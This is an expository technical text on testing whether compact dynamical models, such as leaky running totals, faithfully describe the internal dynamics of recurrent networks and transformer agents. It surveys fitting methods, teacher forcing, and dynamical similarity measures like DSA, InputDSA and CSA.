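If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, PR is k. Suppose a network's variances are 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. They add up to 10, and their squares add up to 65.5, so PR is 100/65.5, or about 1.5. Another common measure is the number of directions needed to cover 90 percent of the variance, which is two here.

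Keeping only the first two directions would be a mistake. Suppose the score for choosing right is 0.1 times the activity along the first direction plus 3 times the activity along the fourth. The first then contributes 0.1² × 8 = 0.08 to the variance of the score, and the fourth contributes 3² × 0.5 = 4.5. The fourth direction has 5 percent of the variance in the activity but accounts for 98 percent of the variance in the score, so a description without it would miss nearly every decision.

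A small difference in activity can also grow large enough to determine the outcome. Near a saddle, a difference of 0.1 along the unstable direction reaches 5.8 after ten steps if it grows by half at each step. In the memory network that Sussillo and Barak studied, the input pulses that switched the memories lay outside the first three principal components. The six trigger units in the noise-driven network are off most of the time, so they may also contribute little to the total variance.

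Conversely, large activity may have no immediate effect on action. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) reviews recordings of substantial motor cortex activity while an animal prepares to move. This activity lies in directions nearly perpendicular to those used during movement, and the muscles do not respond to it.

Variance even depends on arbitrary choices of scale. Suppose a network's units output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but raises the variance of that unit's activity a hundredfold. If each direction in the example is a single unit, rescaling the fourth unit this way raises its variance from 0.5 to 50. It becomes the largest component, and PR falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

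Measuring a direction's influence separately from its variance helps. Control engineers distinguish a direction's controllability, how strongly inputs can drive it, from its observability, how strongly it affects the output. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) calculates both for feedforward networks and combines them to rank directions. The calculation uses a linear approximation around one operating point, so it can miss a direction that matters only for other inputs. The Transmitter's *Trading places* warns that dimensionality reduction can produce illusions even when the reduced version summarises a model's behaviour adequately.

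### State in a transformer agent

Many current agents are language models built as transformers, which pass no fixed-size hidden state from one step to the next. To apply the condition on p to them, a researcher first has to decide what counts as h. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) define a state as the variables that, together with the present input, determine what happens next without the full history. They note that a transformer generating text can also be read as a recurrent system.

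One choice of state is the context, the sequence of text tokens that the model has received and produced. With fixed weights, the context determines the probabilities of the next token. The update rule then only adds a token to the end, so p alone has to extract the description's variables.

Another choice is the cache, which stores activations called keys and values for each earlier token so the model doesn't have to recompute them. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, each token adds 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers, so the cache holds more than 18 million after 1,000 tokens. The model can recompute these numbers from the tokens, so they add no information, but they are the form in which the model uses the earlier tokens.

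An agent's state may include more than its context. When the agent's history gets too long, the surrounding software may drop or summarise the oldest part. Notes that the agent saves to a file are also part of its state if it can read them later.

The layers of a language model form another kind of sequence. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes how each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, a list of activations kept for each token and passed from layer to layer. The model turns the final list into scores for the next token. One can treat the layers as time steps, but each has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step. The process also ends at the last layer, and its results reach later tokens only through the cache and the chosen token.

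If the agent that adds up hints is a recurrent network, it has to carry the total forward, but a transformer could look back at all the hints and add them up again at each step. In both cases, the total read from the residual stream would follow e_t = λ e_{t−1} + u_t perfectly. In the transformer, however, changing the total at one step might have no effect on the next, because the model never uses the old total. Only an intervention, such as replacing the total with its value from another run, would reveal the difference.

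Recent measurements suggest that transformer activity occupies far fewer dimensions than it could. Many use the two-nearest-neighbour method, which compares each point's distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour with its distance r₂ to the second nearest. For n points, the estimated dimension is

d = n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

On a line, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest. In 20 dimensions it is only about 3.5 percent farther, because neighbours can lie in so many directions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) used this ratio to estimate how many dimensions the activations of six models occupy. The estimate peaked at about 19 to 22 in every model, or 1 to 3 percent of the 768 to 2,048 dimensions available. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) found that the estimate for the latest token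 fell rapidly through the layers, in many cases to below ten, while the models' embeddings used nearly the full space.

Other measures of dimension can show the opposite trend. In five of the seven models in *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), the nearest-neighbour estimate fell with depth, while effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activity spans overall, rose. Both can happen at once, just as a long string crumpled into a ball is one-dimensional up close but extends in all three directions. A straight-line map p, such as a weighted sum, may therefore need many more than 20 directions, while a curved map could need fewer.

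The estimates also depend on the method and the data. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found low-dimensional paths in the last layer of a model with 1,536 dimensions, while activity in the first layer resembled random vectors. It treats the estimated dimension only as a rough indicator, because the exact value changed with the distance measure. *Less is More* (2025) found that local dimension varies across regions of a model's activity and drops markedly when the model is trained on a specific task. An estimate from general text may therefore be too high for an agent that does one job.

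Even a reliable estimate of 20 would not mean that an agent has 20 state variables. These studies measure activations within a layer, but an agent's state from earlier in the task is spread across the cache for every layer and every earlier token. A fact from the first page of a long task may be absent from the current activations until the agent needs it, and then determine what the agent does.

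## Fitting a small dynamical model to an agent

A researcher who suspects that an agent keeps a running total can treat the idea like a neuron model. They write down candidate equations, record some episodes, fit the constants by gradient descent and test the result on episodes they left out of the fit. For the agent that adds up hints, the candidate update rule is again e_t = λ e_{t−1} + x_t, with e starting at zero. The output rule needs a smooth threshold so that the loss has a useful gradient. One option gives waiting a score of 0, choosing right a score of (e_t − θ)/δ and choosing left a score of (−e_t − θ)/δ. The probability of choosing right is then

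P(right) = exp((e_t − θ)/δ) / (1 + exp((e_t − θ)/δ) + exp((−e_t − θ)/δ))

where θ is the threshold and δ sets how sharp it is. The loss is the negative log-probability of the agent's recorded actions, −Σ log P(a_t). Its gradient requires the sensitivity of the total to λ, which follows the same kind of rule as the leaky membrane's:

∂e_t/∂λ = e_{t−1} + λ ∂e_{t−1}/∂λ

The researcher should hold out whole episodes, because neighbouring steps of one episode share most of their history. If the agent samples its actions, the researcher can also read the action probabilities, fit the model to them directly, and compute the noise ceiling exactly from them.

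The researcher also has to decide whether to fit the model only to the agent's actions or to its activations as well. Psychologists have long fitted models to actions alone.

### Tiny networks fitted to choices

With the equations above, the researcher must guess the right form before fitting. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) instead fits very small recurrent networks to the choices of individual animals and people, then examines the networks to see what rule they learned.

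The subjects performed six tasks in which they learned from rewards. In the simplest, reversal learning, one of two actions is rewarded more often, and the better action changes without warning. In the two-stage task, each action usually leads to a different one of two states, and the states give rewards at different rates. A harder version also reverses which action usually leads to which state.

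| Task | Subjects | Units in the best small networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys, 10 mice | 2 |
| Two-stage | 4 rats, 10 mice | 2 |
| Two-stage with reversing transitions | 17 mice | 4 |
| Three human tasks | 3,889 people | 5 to 20 |

The team compared the networks with more than 30 classical cognitive models of the animal tasks and more than ten of the human tasks. Many were versions of model-free reinforcement learning, which moves the value Q of the chosen action towards the reward r by the rule Q ← Q + α(r − Q). Others used Bayesian inference to track the probability that an option is currently the better one. For the animals, the team used nested cross-validation, which tests each model on one tenth of the data and uses separate parts of the rest to fit it and choose its settings.

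The small networks predicted choices better than the classical models in every dataset. Ji-An and colleagues describe the gain in log-likelihood per trial as statistically significant but, in some cases, "numerically modest". They mostly compared models with the same number of dynamical variables, which are the quantities that change from trial to trial. This comparison favours the networks, because a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, while a cognitive model has 2 to 10 parameters. Held-out testing guards against overfitting, but some of the gain could come from more flexible update rules rather than better variables.

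A recovery test supports the method. When the team simulated agents with known rules, the networks predicted the agents' choices as well as the true model did, and the best network had the same number of variables as the true model.

To interpret a one-unit network, the team plotted its preference, the log-odds of one action over the other, against how much that preference changed after each possible outcome. For two-unit networks they drew arrows showing how both variables moved. In one monkey's network, the value of an unrewarded action drifted towards the value of the other action:

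Q_chosen ← Q_chosen + α₀ (Q_other − Q_chosen)

Earlier models had the values of unchosen actions decay towards zero. A classical model with the new drift rule outperformed those models and nearly matched the two-unit network. This result is stronger evidence than the network's score alone, because the rule is a short equation that the team could test separately.

Ji-An and colleagues also reached this rule through symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that reproduce the network's updates. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent approach that searches over symbolic models without such a network. The search rewards a good fit and penalises each extra parameter. It also rejects models whose parameters are too strongly correlated, a sign that the data cannot separate them.

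The same analysis works on artificial agents. Ji-An and colleagues trained a 48-unit recurrent network on the two-stage task by reinforcement learning. It earned 0.64 rewards per trial, compared with 0.5 by chance and 0.68 for a player who always knows the correct action. Earlier researchers had interpreted such agents as doing model-based reinforcement learning, which updates the values of the states and calculates each action's value from the states it leads to. But the agent's preferences changed in a pattern that looked more like Bayesian inference with a single variable. The match was not exact, because a given preference and outcome always produce the same change in the Bayesian model, whereas in the agent the change also depended on earlier inputs. One variable therefore described the agent well but did not capture all the information it retained from those inputs.

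The small networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the cognitive models. For one mouse, training a larger network on all the mice and then fitting the small network to the larger one's choice probabilities reduced the number from 3,000 to 350. With an artificial agent, the larger network is unnecessary because researchers can run as many trials as they like and read the agent's choice probabilities directly.

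### Making the variables readable

A network with few units can still be hard to read, because each unit may mix several quantities. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, discourage this by charging the network for the information it uses. Each variable z has its own small network, which outputs a target u and a weight w between the old value and the target:

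z_new = (1 − w) z + w u

The running total has this form, with w = 1 − λ and u = x/(1 − λ).

Every variable, and every input to an update network, has to pass through a noisy channel called a bottleneck. The bottleneck multiplies the value by m and adds random noise of variance s². Training adjusts both numbers, and the loss includes a cost for each value that passes through:

½ (m²z² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

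When m is 0 and s² is 1, the channel transmits only noise and its penalty is zero. Transmitting a value of 1 with m = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01 incurs a penalty of about 2.3. The total loss is the prediction error plus β times the sum of these penalties, so a channel stays open only if it improves the predictions enough to offset its weighted penalty.

Miller and colleagues tested the method by fitting networks with five variables to simulated agents with known rules. One agent tracked the values of two actions separately. The network fitted to it used two variables, each of which changed only after the corresponding action. Another agent added up clicks from the left and right until the total reached a bound. After training on 200,000 trials, the network fitted to this agent used one variable, which closely followed the agent's total.

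They then fitted recordings of rats that heard clicks from two speakers and had to choose the side with more clicks. The network received the number of clicks in each 10 ms bin and predicted only the final choice. In one fit, it used a single variable that added up clicks and drifted towards zero when there were none, much like the running total with λ below 1. In another, it also used a second variable that dropped after every click, recovered gradually and reduced the effect of further clicks while it was low. This matches the sensory adaptation in earlier models of the task.

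The number of variables depends on β. For one rat choosing between two levers whose values changed, a high β gave one variable that mixed seeking rewards with repeating earlier choices. Lower values of β gave two variables, then three. On the simulated data, accuracy dropped clearly when the model became too simple, so Miller and colleagues could identify the right structure by fitting networks at nine values of β and choosing the simplest that predicted well. The drop may be less clear for a rat or a trained agent.

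Miller and colleagues also fitted ordinary two-unit networks to the simulated agents. These often recovered the two separate action values, but they spread the click counter's single total over both units. Larger networks predicted the rats' choices slightly better than two-unit networks, which suggests that two-unit networks are slightly too simple to describe the rats' behaviour. Ji-An and colleagues used different datasets and a modified architecture, so their results do not directly contradict these.

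### Adding the activations

A fit to choices infers the internal variables from their effects. With access to the hidden state h, a researcher can look for them directly. For the running total, this means adding a term to the loss:

L = −Σ log P(a_t) + c Σ (w·h_t + b − e_t)²

Here w·h_t is a weighted sum of the activations, and c sets how much the activations count relative to the actions. The weights w and offset b define the map p used in the earlier condition. Because the recorded hints drive e, the loss penalises the useless map that sends every hidden state to zero.

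If the researcher does not know what to look for, they can fit a latent dynamical model. This has a few unobserved variables z, an update rule and a map back to the activity:

z_{t+1} = f(z_t, u_t)

h_t ≈ D z_t

where u_t is the input and D is a table of weights. The function f might be a small network. Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, use one built from straight-line pieces:

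z_t = A z_{t−1} + W₁ max(0, W₂ z_{t−1} + h₂) + h₁

Within each piece the system is linear, so a researcher can calculate its fixed points and cycles exactly, without a numerical search.

Fitting only the activations favours directions with high variance, which may have little effect on what the agent does. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), a survey, describes two methods that address this in brain recordings. DPAD divides the variables into those that predict behaviour and those that only explain the remaining activity. BRAID also gives the model the external inputs, so it can separate changes caused by an input from changes that would have happened anyway. The inputs matter for agents too, because if a hint repeats at every step, a model without inputs could attribute the hint's continuing effect to memory.

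If the description matches the activations well, the researcher should also fit it to an untrained copy of the network as a control, and check that the match is clearly worse. An untrained recurrent network also retains traces of its recent inputs, and a weighted sum of its 64 activations can often reconstruct a fading total of those inputs.

### An accumulator with the wrong leak

Even with the right variable, a small error in the update rule can matter a lot. Suppose an agent is meant to accumulate evidence that leaks away with a time constant of 200 ms, and to act when the total reaches 15. It updates every 10 ms, so the decay factor should be exp(−10/200) = 0.951. The agent works as intended, but a fit to its activations gives 0.97.

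The two values are hard to tell apart from one-step predictions. If the total is 10, the agent's next total is 9.51 plus the new evidence, and the model predicts 9.70 plus the new evidence. If the evidence varies randomly from step to step, the model explains 99.96 percent of the variance in the next total. This is weak evidence for the model, because a model with no leak would explain 99.8 percent.

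The difference grows over time. A decay factor of 0.97 implies a time constant of −10/ln 0.97 = 328 ms. After one second, or 100 steps, the agent retains 0.7 percent of a piece of evidence and the model retains 4.8 percent, about seven times as much.

The researcher can see this with a free-running prediction, which sets the model's total once, at the start of the episode, and then supplies only the evidence, so each new total depends on the model's previous one. With the same random evidence, the fitted model now explains about 85 percent of the variance in the agent's total. The model with no leak does far worse, and after one second its squared error averages more than six times that variance.

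The error also affects when the model acts. Under steady evidence of 1 per step, the agent reaches its threshold after 270 ms and the model after 200 ms. A researcher who also fits the threshold could raise it to 18.5, so that the model acts at 270 ms too. But if the evidence is 0.6 per step, the agent's total levels off at 12.3 and the agent never acts, while the model's total levels off at 20 and the model acts after 860 ms. Held-out episodes with evidence of only one strength would not reveal this error.

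Replaying recorded observations tests the small model's internal update. When actions affect what the agent observes, a free-running test can also let the model act in the environment by itself. This tests whether its mistakes add up, since one wrong turn in a maze changes everything it sees afterwards. The test in the tiny-network comparison was less demanding because, although the networks' hidden states ran freely, the networks received the subject's actual previous choice and reward at every trial.

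### Teacher forcing and chaos

Training on free runs is the direct way to improve free-running accuracy. A wrong leak value then produces large errors and a strong gradient to correct it. This works for the accumulator but fails for chaotic systems, because their gradients explode.

A simple example is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Each step doubles any small difference between two values. After 30 steps, the derivative of the state with respect to the starting value is 2³⁰, more than a billion, so the gradient is useless for fitting.

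*On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) proved that this problem is unavoidable for the common types of recurrent network. The loss gradients stay bounded however long the run if the network settles into a stable fixed point or cycle, but they diverge for almost every starting state if it is chaotic. A special architecture cannot fix this, because a network that faithfully reproduces a chaotic system has to be chaotic itself.

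The usual remedy is teacher forcing, which replaces the model's state with one inferred from the data during training. Forcing at every step keeps the model on track but turns the task into one-step prediction, which hardly penalised the wrong leak. Mikhaeil and colleagues instead recommend forcing only occasionally, at intervals based on how fast nearby states separate. Hess and colleagues use partial forcing at every step:

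z̃_t = (1 − α) z_t + α z̄_t

Here z_t is the model's state, z̄_t is the state inferred from the data, and the model computes its next state from the mixture z̃_t. With α = 0 there is no forcing, and with α = 1 the model computes each next state from the data-inferred state alone. This resembles data assimilation, which also pulls a simulation towards recorded data.

Each step back in time now multiplies the gradient by an extra factor of 1 − α. For the doubling rule, α = 0.5 exactly cancels the growth. More generally, Hess and colleagues proved that gradients stay bounded if

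α = 1 − 1/σ

where σ is the most that any single step can stretch a small difference. A larger α makes the gradients vanish, so training loses information about slow processes. *Double projection for reconstructing dynamical systems* (2025) uses this method as its state-of-the-art comparison for deterministic models, and tries six values of α from 0 to 0.5.

Forcing is unnecessary for many agents and can do harm. In the maze agents described earlier, small disturbances died away once the agent had settled on a route, so gradients through a good model of these agents should not explode. In the accumulator, an α of only 0.1 would make errors fade with a time constant of 64 ms instead of 200 ms. The loss would then depend less on the leak, which the researcher wants to measure.

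As with data assimilation, the test has to run without the corrections. If the system is chaotic, even a perfect model cannot match the recording point by point for long. Under the doubling rule, an error of one millionth in the starting state grows to about the whole range in 20 steps. Hess and colleagues therefore check whether the model reproduces the system's long-run behaviour, such as the shape of the region its states settle into and the frequencies in its activity.

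### Different dynamics for the same task

A model can pass a free-running test on actions and still have the wrong internal dynamics. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained networks to solve the same tasks in different ways.

They first trained a reference network on a task. They then trained a second network with a loss that added a penalty for similarity:

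L′ = L + c S

S measures how well a weighted sum of the second network's activity predicts the first network's activity. Qian and Pehlevan excluded the part of the activity that produces the output, since two networks that solve the same task have to share it. The direction of the prediction matters because, if S measured how well the first network's activity predicted the second's, the second network could copy the first's solution and lower the penalty by adding irrelevant activity. A third network received a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

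For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, varying the random starting weights and their scale. These networks consistently found the same kind of solution. The penalised networks did not:

| Task | Ordinary networks | Penalised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Add up one of two noisy signals, depending on a cue | A line of near-fixed points for each cue | Oscillations around unstable fixed points |
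| Remember the last pulse on each of three inputs | Eight stable fixed points | Oscillations, with no stable fixed points for the memories |
| Remember an angle through a delay | A ring of fixed points | Rotating activity that preserves the order of the angles |

The second task is essentially the one that Sussillo and Barak used to demonstrate their search for fixed points. Someone who had analysed only ordinary networks could easily have concluded that the task requires stable fixed points, and finding them in 40 networks would have seemed like strong confirmation.

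The networks' behaviour was similar but not identical. Ordinary networks usually did better under the training conditions, and the penalised networks made small but visible errors on the three-input task. On the angle task, the first penalised network did much better than the ordinary ones when noise was high and the delay was long, but much worse when the delay was short. Unusual test conditions can therefore help distinguish mechanisms that look alike in typical episodes.

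These results show only that a task does not determine the mechanism that solves it. The earlier example shows that identical behaviour does not determine the mechanism either, since a transformer that adds up all the hints again at each step can make exactly the same choices as a network that carries a running total. Qian and Pehlevan add evidence that gradient descent can find such alternatives, at least when the loss pushes it away from the usual solution.

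The same description can fit networks with different dynamics. In the first task, every network has to output the sum so far at every step, so "it keeps a running total" is roughly true of both kinds. They differ in how they hold the total, which matters if the description claims that activity stays still between inputs. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) stress in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* that activity can have a similar shape in two systems that follow different rules.

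Mistakes can reveal more about the mechanism than correct answers. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the characteristic errors that people and animals make in a cognitive task, rather than to perform it perfectly. Because there were too few real responses to train on, they generated more with a statistical model of the behaviour. The trained networks correctly predicted qualitative features of earlier recordings from macaques. This suggests that a detailed fit to behaviour can narrow down the internal dynamics, though several mechanisms could still produce the same qualitative features.

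### From the small model to the large agent

If a two-variable model predicts a large agent's choices on held-out episodes as well as the agent's own probabilities do, then two variables are enough to summarise how the agent's past affects its choices in those episodes. The agent may still store much more, and may use it in other tasks. Ji-An and colleagues point out that this count of variables can also be too low if a variable changes too slowly to show up in the data, or too high if a small network needs extra units to reproduce one strongly curved update rule.

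Rare behaviour also has little effect on an average score. If a model usually gives the agent's action a probability of 0.9, its average loss is 0.105 per decision. If one decision in a thousand follows a different rule, and the model gives the agent's action there a probability of only 0.01, the average rises to 0.110. A researcher who cares about those decisions has to look for the episodes with the worst predictions, or design episodes that would trigger the other rule.

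The fit is more informative when it rules out an explanation. The 48-unit agent's choices were hard to reconcile with model-based learning, although earlier researchers had thought those choices supported it. Similarly, if no leaky total could match the accumulator's choices across several strengths of evidence, the proposed description would be wrong, whatever the agent's activations looked like. Miller and colleagues regard a successful fit to behaviour as a hypothesis that still needs to be tested with experiments.

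Activations make that hypothesis more specific. If a weighted sum of the agent's activations follows the proposed total through free runs, and follows it much more closely than in an untrained network, the agent's activity contains the total and updates it as described, at least in the episodes tested. A transformer that adds up the hints from scratch at each step could also pass this test.

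## Testing whether two systems have the same dynamics

The fits so far try to match each variable in a description with a weighted sum of the agent's activations. A network could hold the right variable in another form, such as its square root, and a weighted sum would then match it poorly even if the network updated the variable exactly as described. A fairer test allows the network's states to be relabelled and checks only whether they change by the same rule as the states in the description. Several methods attempt this, but they use different criteria for whether two rules are the same.

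Similar activity is weak evidence that two systems share the same dynamics. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of small noisy network that neuroscientists use as models of decision-making. One has two stable fixed points, one has a line of them, and one has a single fixed point that activity decays back to. With suitably tuned inputs, all three produced the same average trajectories, so comparing the trajectories' shapes could not distinguish the networks. The opposite error is also possible, because networks with the same dynamics can produce trajectories with different shapes.

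### Conjugacy and orbital equivalence

Suppose one system follows the rule x_next = f(x) and another follows y_next = g(y). They are topologically conjugate if there is a continuous relabelling φ, with a continuous inverse, such that

φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x))

for every state x. This is the earlier condition on a mechanistic description, except that a description's map can discard information. Mathematicians call a map that does so a semiconjugacy, and *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) calls the resulting smaller system a topological factor of the larger one. A short description of a large network can only be a factor, because a continuous relabelling with a continuous inverse can't change the number of dimensions.

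Conjugate systems have matching fixed points and cycles, with the same stability, but they can run at different speeds. For example, the relabelling y = x|x|, which squares x but keeps its sign, turns dx/dt = −x into dy/dt = −2y. When x falls from 3 to 1.5, y falls from 9 to 2.25, so y decays twice as fast. The relabelling is continuous in both directions, so the two systems are conjugate. A similar relabelling works for the accumulator with the wrong leak. When no new evidence arrives, raising the agent's total to the power 0.61 turns its decay factor of 0.951 into the fitted model's 0.97, so a test for topological conjugacy can't confirm a stated time constant.

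One way to make the test stricter is to require a relabelling that is smooth in both directions. This excludes x|x|, because its inverse, a signed square root, is infinitely steep at zero. *Neural Vector Field Transformations* (2026) includes a proof that smooth relabellings preserve the rates at which disturbances grow or shrink near a fixed point, whereas relabellings that are only continuous need not.

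The other way is to include the inputs. If the agent's total and the model's total both start at zero, a single hint of size x brings each of them to x, so any relabelling that works for every input must map x to itself. That relabelling changes nothing, so the two decay factors must be equal.

Two systems are orbitally equivalent if the trajectories of one, once relabelled, follow the same paths as those of the other in the same direction, at any speed. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) defines conjugacy as the special case in which the timing also matches.

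| Relation | Stability of fixed points | Period of a cycle | Decay rate near a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital equivalence | Same | Can differ | Can differ |
| Topological conjugacy | Same | Same | Can differ |
| Conjugacy, smooth in both directions | Same | Same | Same |

### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Finding φ directly is hard because infinitely many relabellings are possible. Ostrow and colleagues' method, Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), avoids the search by approximating each system with a linear one.

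Tracking extra quantities can make a nonlinear system linear. For example, the rule x → 0.9x, y → 0.5y + x² is nonlinear, but the quantity w = x² follows w → 0.81w, so x, y and w together follow a linear rule. Koopman theory generalises this idea, but most systems would need infinitely many extra quantities, so in practice the linear rule is an approximation.

DSA gets its extra quantities from the past. It combines the activity at each moment with the activity at a number of earlier moments, which can also make up for variables that nobody recorded. It keeps the r main directions of the combined data, v, and fits a matrix A by least squares so that v_{t+1} ≈ A v_t. Doing this for both systems gives A₁ and A₂. The distance between them is

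d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ Cᵀ‖

where the minimum runs over all rotations and reflections C, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If A₁ multiplies its two directions by 0.9 and 0.5, and A₂ multiplies its own by 0.5 and 0.9, swapping the directions gives a distance of zero.

Rotations leave decay rates unchanged, so this distance can detect a difference in speed that topological conjugacy cannot. But the distance may be small. For one-variable systems with decay factors of 0.951 and 0.97, d is only 0.019. Ostrow and colleagues also use an angular version, which ranges from 0 to π. It does not depend on the overall size of the matrices, so it would be zero here.

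In their largest comparison, they trained 240 networks of 50 units on Sussillo and Barak's three-input memory task. The networks had four architectures, but all used eight stable fixed points. Comparing the shapes of their activity grouped the networks by architecture, while the DSA distances were close to zero and revealed almost nothing about architecture. DSA also separated the three decision-making networks almost perfectly, because noise kept disturbing the activity and the networks responded differently to the disturbances, even though their average trajectories did not differ.

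Another test used a ring attractor, a network whose bump of activity can rest anywhere on a ring. Distorting the activity without breaking the ring left the angular distance from the least distorted version between 0.05 and 0.12. Turning a line of resting places into a closed ring made the distance from the original line jump to almost π/2.

*Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) describes a harder version of the decision-making test, in which the three systems have the same noise correlations as well as the same averages. DSA still separated them when its settings were well chosen, but it does not distinguish systems that differ only in how noisy they are.

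A DSA distance has no natural cut-off, so it needs a baseline. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) used the distances between copies of a network trained from different random starting weights. They took a recurrent network trained on symbolic descriptions of objects, froze its recurrent weights, and retrained its input and output layers on images. With at least five principal components, its distances from networks trained on images from the start were within the range of those networks' distances from each other. A network with untrained recurrent weights was much farther from them. Each trial lasted only six frames, so the test could easily have missed differences in slow dynamics.

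Someone checking a description of an agent could likewise train several networks to follow the description, measure the distances between them, and see whether the agent's distances from the networks fall within that range. If they do, the agent's recorded activity evolves about as the description requires in the directions with the most variance, which are the ones DSA kept. Those directions may leave out a small signal that controls the agent's choices. A large distance is harder to interpret, since it might reflect different dynamics, different inputs or unrelated activity in the agent.

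Each DSA comparison takes between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a graphics processor, so comparing many networks takes a lot of computation. Behrad and colleagues developed a faster version, fastDSA, that keeps the same definition of similarity. It chooses r automatically by discarding directions too weak to distinguish from noise. In a test on a three-variable chaotic system spread across 128 noisy measurements, this rule correctly kept three directions at moderate noise levels. FastDSA also speeds up the search for C by not forcing C back to an exact rotation after every step.

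### Separating the system from its inputs

DSA has no term for inputs, so two copies of one agent can look different if they receive different observations. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, add one:

v_{t+1} = A v_t + B u_t

where u is the input and B describes how it enters. They then compare the lists K = (B, AB, A²B, …), which show how a unit of input affects the state immediately, one step later, two steps later and so on. The method finds the rotation that best aligns the two lists, then gives separate scores for A and B.

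For a running total, K is 1, λ, λ² and so on. As in a free-running prediction, a wrong leak is easier to detect over many steps. With factors of 0.951 and 0.97, the difference between the two lists over 100 steps is nearly 40 percent as large as the agent's list.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks that combined one of two internal rules with one of two ways of receiving input. The method had access to only two of each network's 20 dimensions. In one example, the internal scores separated the networks by rule at 0.94, where 1 is perfect separation, compared with 0.6 for a version that ignored inputs. The input scores separated the networks at 0.83.

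They also trained 15 agents by reinforcement learning to find the source of a simulated odour plume. They compared the five best agents, which succeeded in 20 to 65 percent of episodes, with five that never succeeded. The successful agents responded to inputs in similar ways, and differently from the failed ones. The two groups' internal dynamics did not differ significantly. This suggests that the agents' success depended mainly on how they responded to wind and odour, though five agents per group is a small sample.

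For an agent, the input u should include everything that reaches the network. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) combines the current observation with the previous action and reward. InputDSA assumes that inputs add to the state, so it may misdescribe an input that changes how the state decays. It also cannot separate the effects of the input and the state when the input is a linear function of the state. This can happen in an agent because its actions affect what it observes. A researcher can avoid the problem by feeding the agent observations that do not depend on its actions.

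### The case against free rotations

In July 2026, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argued that aligning matrices by rotation is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

It isn't necessary because many valid relabellings do not correspond to rotations. For example, the system

x → 0.9x + y, y → 0.5y

becomes x → 0.9x, y → 0.5y if one relabels x as x + 2.5y. These are the same dynamics in different coordinates, but no rotation turns one matrix into the other, and the smallest distance is 0.85. DSA's usual procedure first rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance. This removes linear distortions like this one if the two recordings visit corresponding states, but it does not remove curved ones.

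Two systems can also have matching exact linear versions without being conjugate. Suppose one system consists of all sequences of two symbols that extend infinitely in both directions, with a rule that shifts a sequence by one place at each step, and a second system does the same with three symbols. Their exact linear versions match under the infinite-dimensional equivalent of a rotation. But the shift leaves two sequences unchanged in the first system (all 0s and all 1s) and three in the second. A relabelling must match fixed points with fixed points, so the systems can't be conjugate. These shifts are as unpredictable as coin tosses or dice rolls, so this counterexample matters more for DSA's theory than for an agent whose activity settles into fixed points or loops.

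Godara and colleagues' alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), allows only alignments that come from a relabelling. The researcher supplies a family of relabellings φ_θ and a set of functions to measure, such as sines and cosines of the state. For each θ, the method fits a matrix P_θ that describes how the relabelling changes these measurements. The distance is

d = min ‖P_θ A₁ − A₂ P_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖

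where the minimum is over θ. If the systems are conjugate and the measurements are rich enough, the right θ makes this close to zero.

They tested both methods on the logistic map, x → kx(1 − x), at ten values of k from 2, where x settles to a fixed point, to 4, where it is chaotic. They calculated the distances between all pairs of these systems, then relabelled each state x of one system in each pair as x + θ sin(πx) and calculated the distances again. A method that detects conjugacy should give nearly the same distances both times. As θ increased to 0.3, the correlation between DSA's old and new distances fell below 0.5, while CSA's stayed close to 1. CSA also recovered the θ they had used.

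Another test used the same systems but measured one side of the comparison with sines and cosines and the other with polynomials. The new distances correlated with the original ones at 0.98 for CSA and 0.67 for DSA.

DSA normally uses past activity, but the logistic-map tests used chosen functions of the state. Godara and colleagues therefore also tested delay-embedded data from a simple rule that pulls a number towards ½. When they relabelled the system with a wavy curve, DSA's normalised distance rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8, while CSA's never exceeded about 0.08. So DSA can give a large distance between conjugate systems even on the kind of data it was designed for.

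However, every experiment used systems with a single variable and gave CSA a family of relabellings that contained the true one. The tests show that CSA's criterion works when the right relabelling is available, but not that anyone could find that relabelling for a 64-unit agent. Godara and colleagues suggest using invertible neural networks as the family for larger systems, but did not test this.

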